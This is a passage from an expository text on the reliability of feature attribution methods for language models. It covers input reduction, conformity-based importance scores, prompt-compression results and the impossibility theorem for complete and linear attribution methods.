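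For a reading-comprehension model, the question was shortened and the paragraph was left unchanged. "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did". The model still gave the correct answer, "Colorado Springs experiments", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. With a search over several deletion orders, the questions shrank to an average of 2.3 words, and so did questions about images. When the model had to judge whether one sentence followed from another, the second sentence shrank to an average of 1.5 words.

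People did much worse when they saw only the remaining words. Their score on the reading questions fell from 80.6 to 31.7, and their accuracy on the image questions fell from 76% to 41%. When shown a reduced question next to one with words deleted at random, they were almost evenly split over which was better.

Feng and colleagues report that the linear approximation picked the same words for deletion as removing each word and measuring the change, so it was accurate enough here. The problem was in the model, as shown by the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", which was asked about a paragraph that describes both teams. "Broncos" had the lowest weight. Without it, the question no longer had a definite answer, but the model was just as confident, so the low weight correctly showed that the model wasn't using the word.

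The remaining words also don't explain the original prediction. Each deletion creates a new text with new weights, which can differ drastically from the old ones. In a question about a company that won a free advertisement, "advertisement" went from most to least important after one other word was deleted. Those weights came from removing words one at a time, so exact measurements are unstable too. The procedure also searches for a short text that keeps the label, and a search over enough texts will find some strange ones.

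Feng and colleagues mainly blame overconfidence, since models are never trained to give nonsense low confidence. They fine-tuned the models to spread probability over the answers when given reduced texts. Accuracy on normal questions hardly changed, but the reduced reading questions grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words. One that had been reduced to "did" became "spend Astor money on ?". People's score on the reduced questions rose to 51.6. Fine-tuning on texts with randomly deleted words didn't help.

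Wallace and colleagues, who had all worked on input reduction, concluded that confidence is the wrong thing to measure and replaced it with conformity. To compute conformity, they store the network's internal vectors for every training example, find the 75 examples nearest to the text at each layer, and take the share whose label matches the prediction. A word's importance is the drop in conformity when it is removed. Classifying by nearest neighbours was nearly as accurate as using the softmax, with 86.6% against 86.7% for an LSTM on the sentiment treebank.

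The new weights were sparser, highlighting 3.7 words per sentence compared with 5.3 for gradient times input. They were also better at exposing known shortcuts in the sentence-pair data, where "cat" often signals a contradiction. In such examples, "cat" had an average rank of 1.4 by conformity and 3.6 by confidence. Dividing all logits by one constant, a common correction for overconfidence, did not help because it lowers confidence for both complete and shortened texts.

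Conformity may well be a better indicator of whether evidence is present, but it explains the nearest-neighbour classifier. Explaining the softmax probability still requires weights for that probability. Wallace and colleagues also didn't repeat input reduction with conformity, so they left open whether it would keep the remaining words from being nonsensical.

Current language models also tolerate large deletions. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) removed an average of 65% of the characters from prompts with worked examples while preserving the content of the models' output. *FrugalPrompt* (2025) dropped the 20% of prompt tokens with the lowest weights, and most models performed as well as before on four tasks. Neither paper replicates input reduction. Deleting redundant words is quite different from reducing a question to nonsense. In addition, the first paper used no gradients, and the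 second took its weights from separate, smaller models.

### What the impossibility theorem covers

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives the most general negative result. The result concerns methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity. Completeness is measured here against the score's average over the baseline inputs. Linearity here means that if the score is a sum of separate functions of each feature, every feature gets the weight it would get on its own. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

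Someone who sees only the weights has to choose between two ways the score could behave, such as rising or falling, when one feature moves within a fixed distance $\delta$ of its current value. For each behaviour, the person can guarantee some probability of answering correctly for every model that shows it. Guessing at random gives two probabilities that add up to 1. By Theorem 3.3, no rule based on a complete and linear method can achieve a higher sum, provided the baseline extends outside the interval and the models are flexible enough, as ReLU networks generally are.

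Completeness ties a feature's weight to the distant baseline, so the weight need not reflect how the function behaves near the input. For example, with a single feature whose baseline is 0 and input is 1, the function $f(x)=x$ gives a weight of $f(1)-f(0)=1$. A function that rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1.5 at $x=0.5$, then falls steadily through 1 at $x=1$, gives the same weight, even though it is decreasing near the input while $f(x)=x$ is increasing.

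This is a worst case over all models in the class, and trained networks might not reach it. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this on five tabular and three image datasets, but no text, moving each feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing almost everywhere. The plain gradient was sometimes much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

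The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient or to gradient times input, because neither is complete. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that, for small enough changes to a feature, the gradient perfectly separates models whose score changes by at most $\delta\varepsilon/2$ from those whose score changes by at least $\delta\varepsilon$.

As printed, that proposition is too strong because it claims that one $\delta$ works for every differentiable model. For any fixed $\delta$, a sufficiently steep parabola with its minimum at the input has a gradient of zero and still exceeds the upper threshold. The claim holds if the second derivative with respect to the feature is at most $L$ in absolute value for every model considered and $\delta\le\varepsilon/(2L)$. The gradient is therefore informative over a wider range around the input when the score curves less.

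The best defence of the gradient against the other results is also that the derivative is correct in each case. The score of Wang and colleagues' merged classifier does change steeply with tiny changes in the first word's embedding, and the gradient measures this correctly. The gradient of a shifted logit is correct for that logit. Dombrowski and colleagues' two pictures have different heatmaps because the slopes at those two points differ.

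The defence is of limited use for text, because words can't be changed by infinitesimal amounts. In the altered toy classifier, the gradient at "not" is correctly zero, but replacing the word still changes the score by 4. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on enough changed inputs to answer it. They estimate that this can take about 20,000 runs for ten continuous features. Measuring the effect of replacing one particular word with another takes one extra run.
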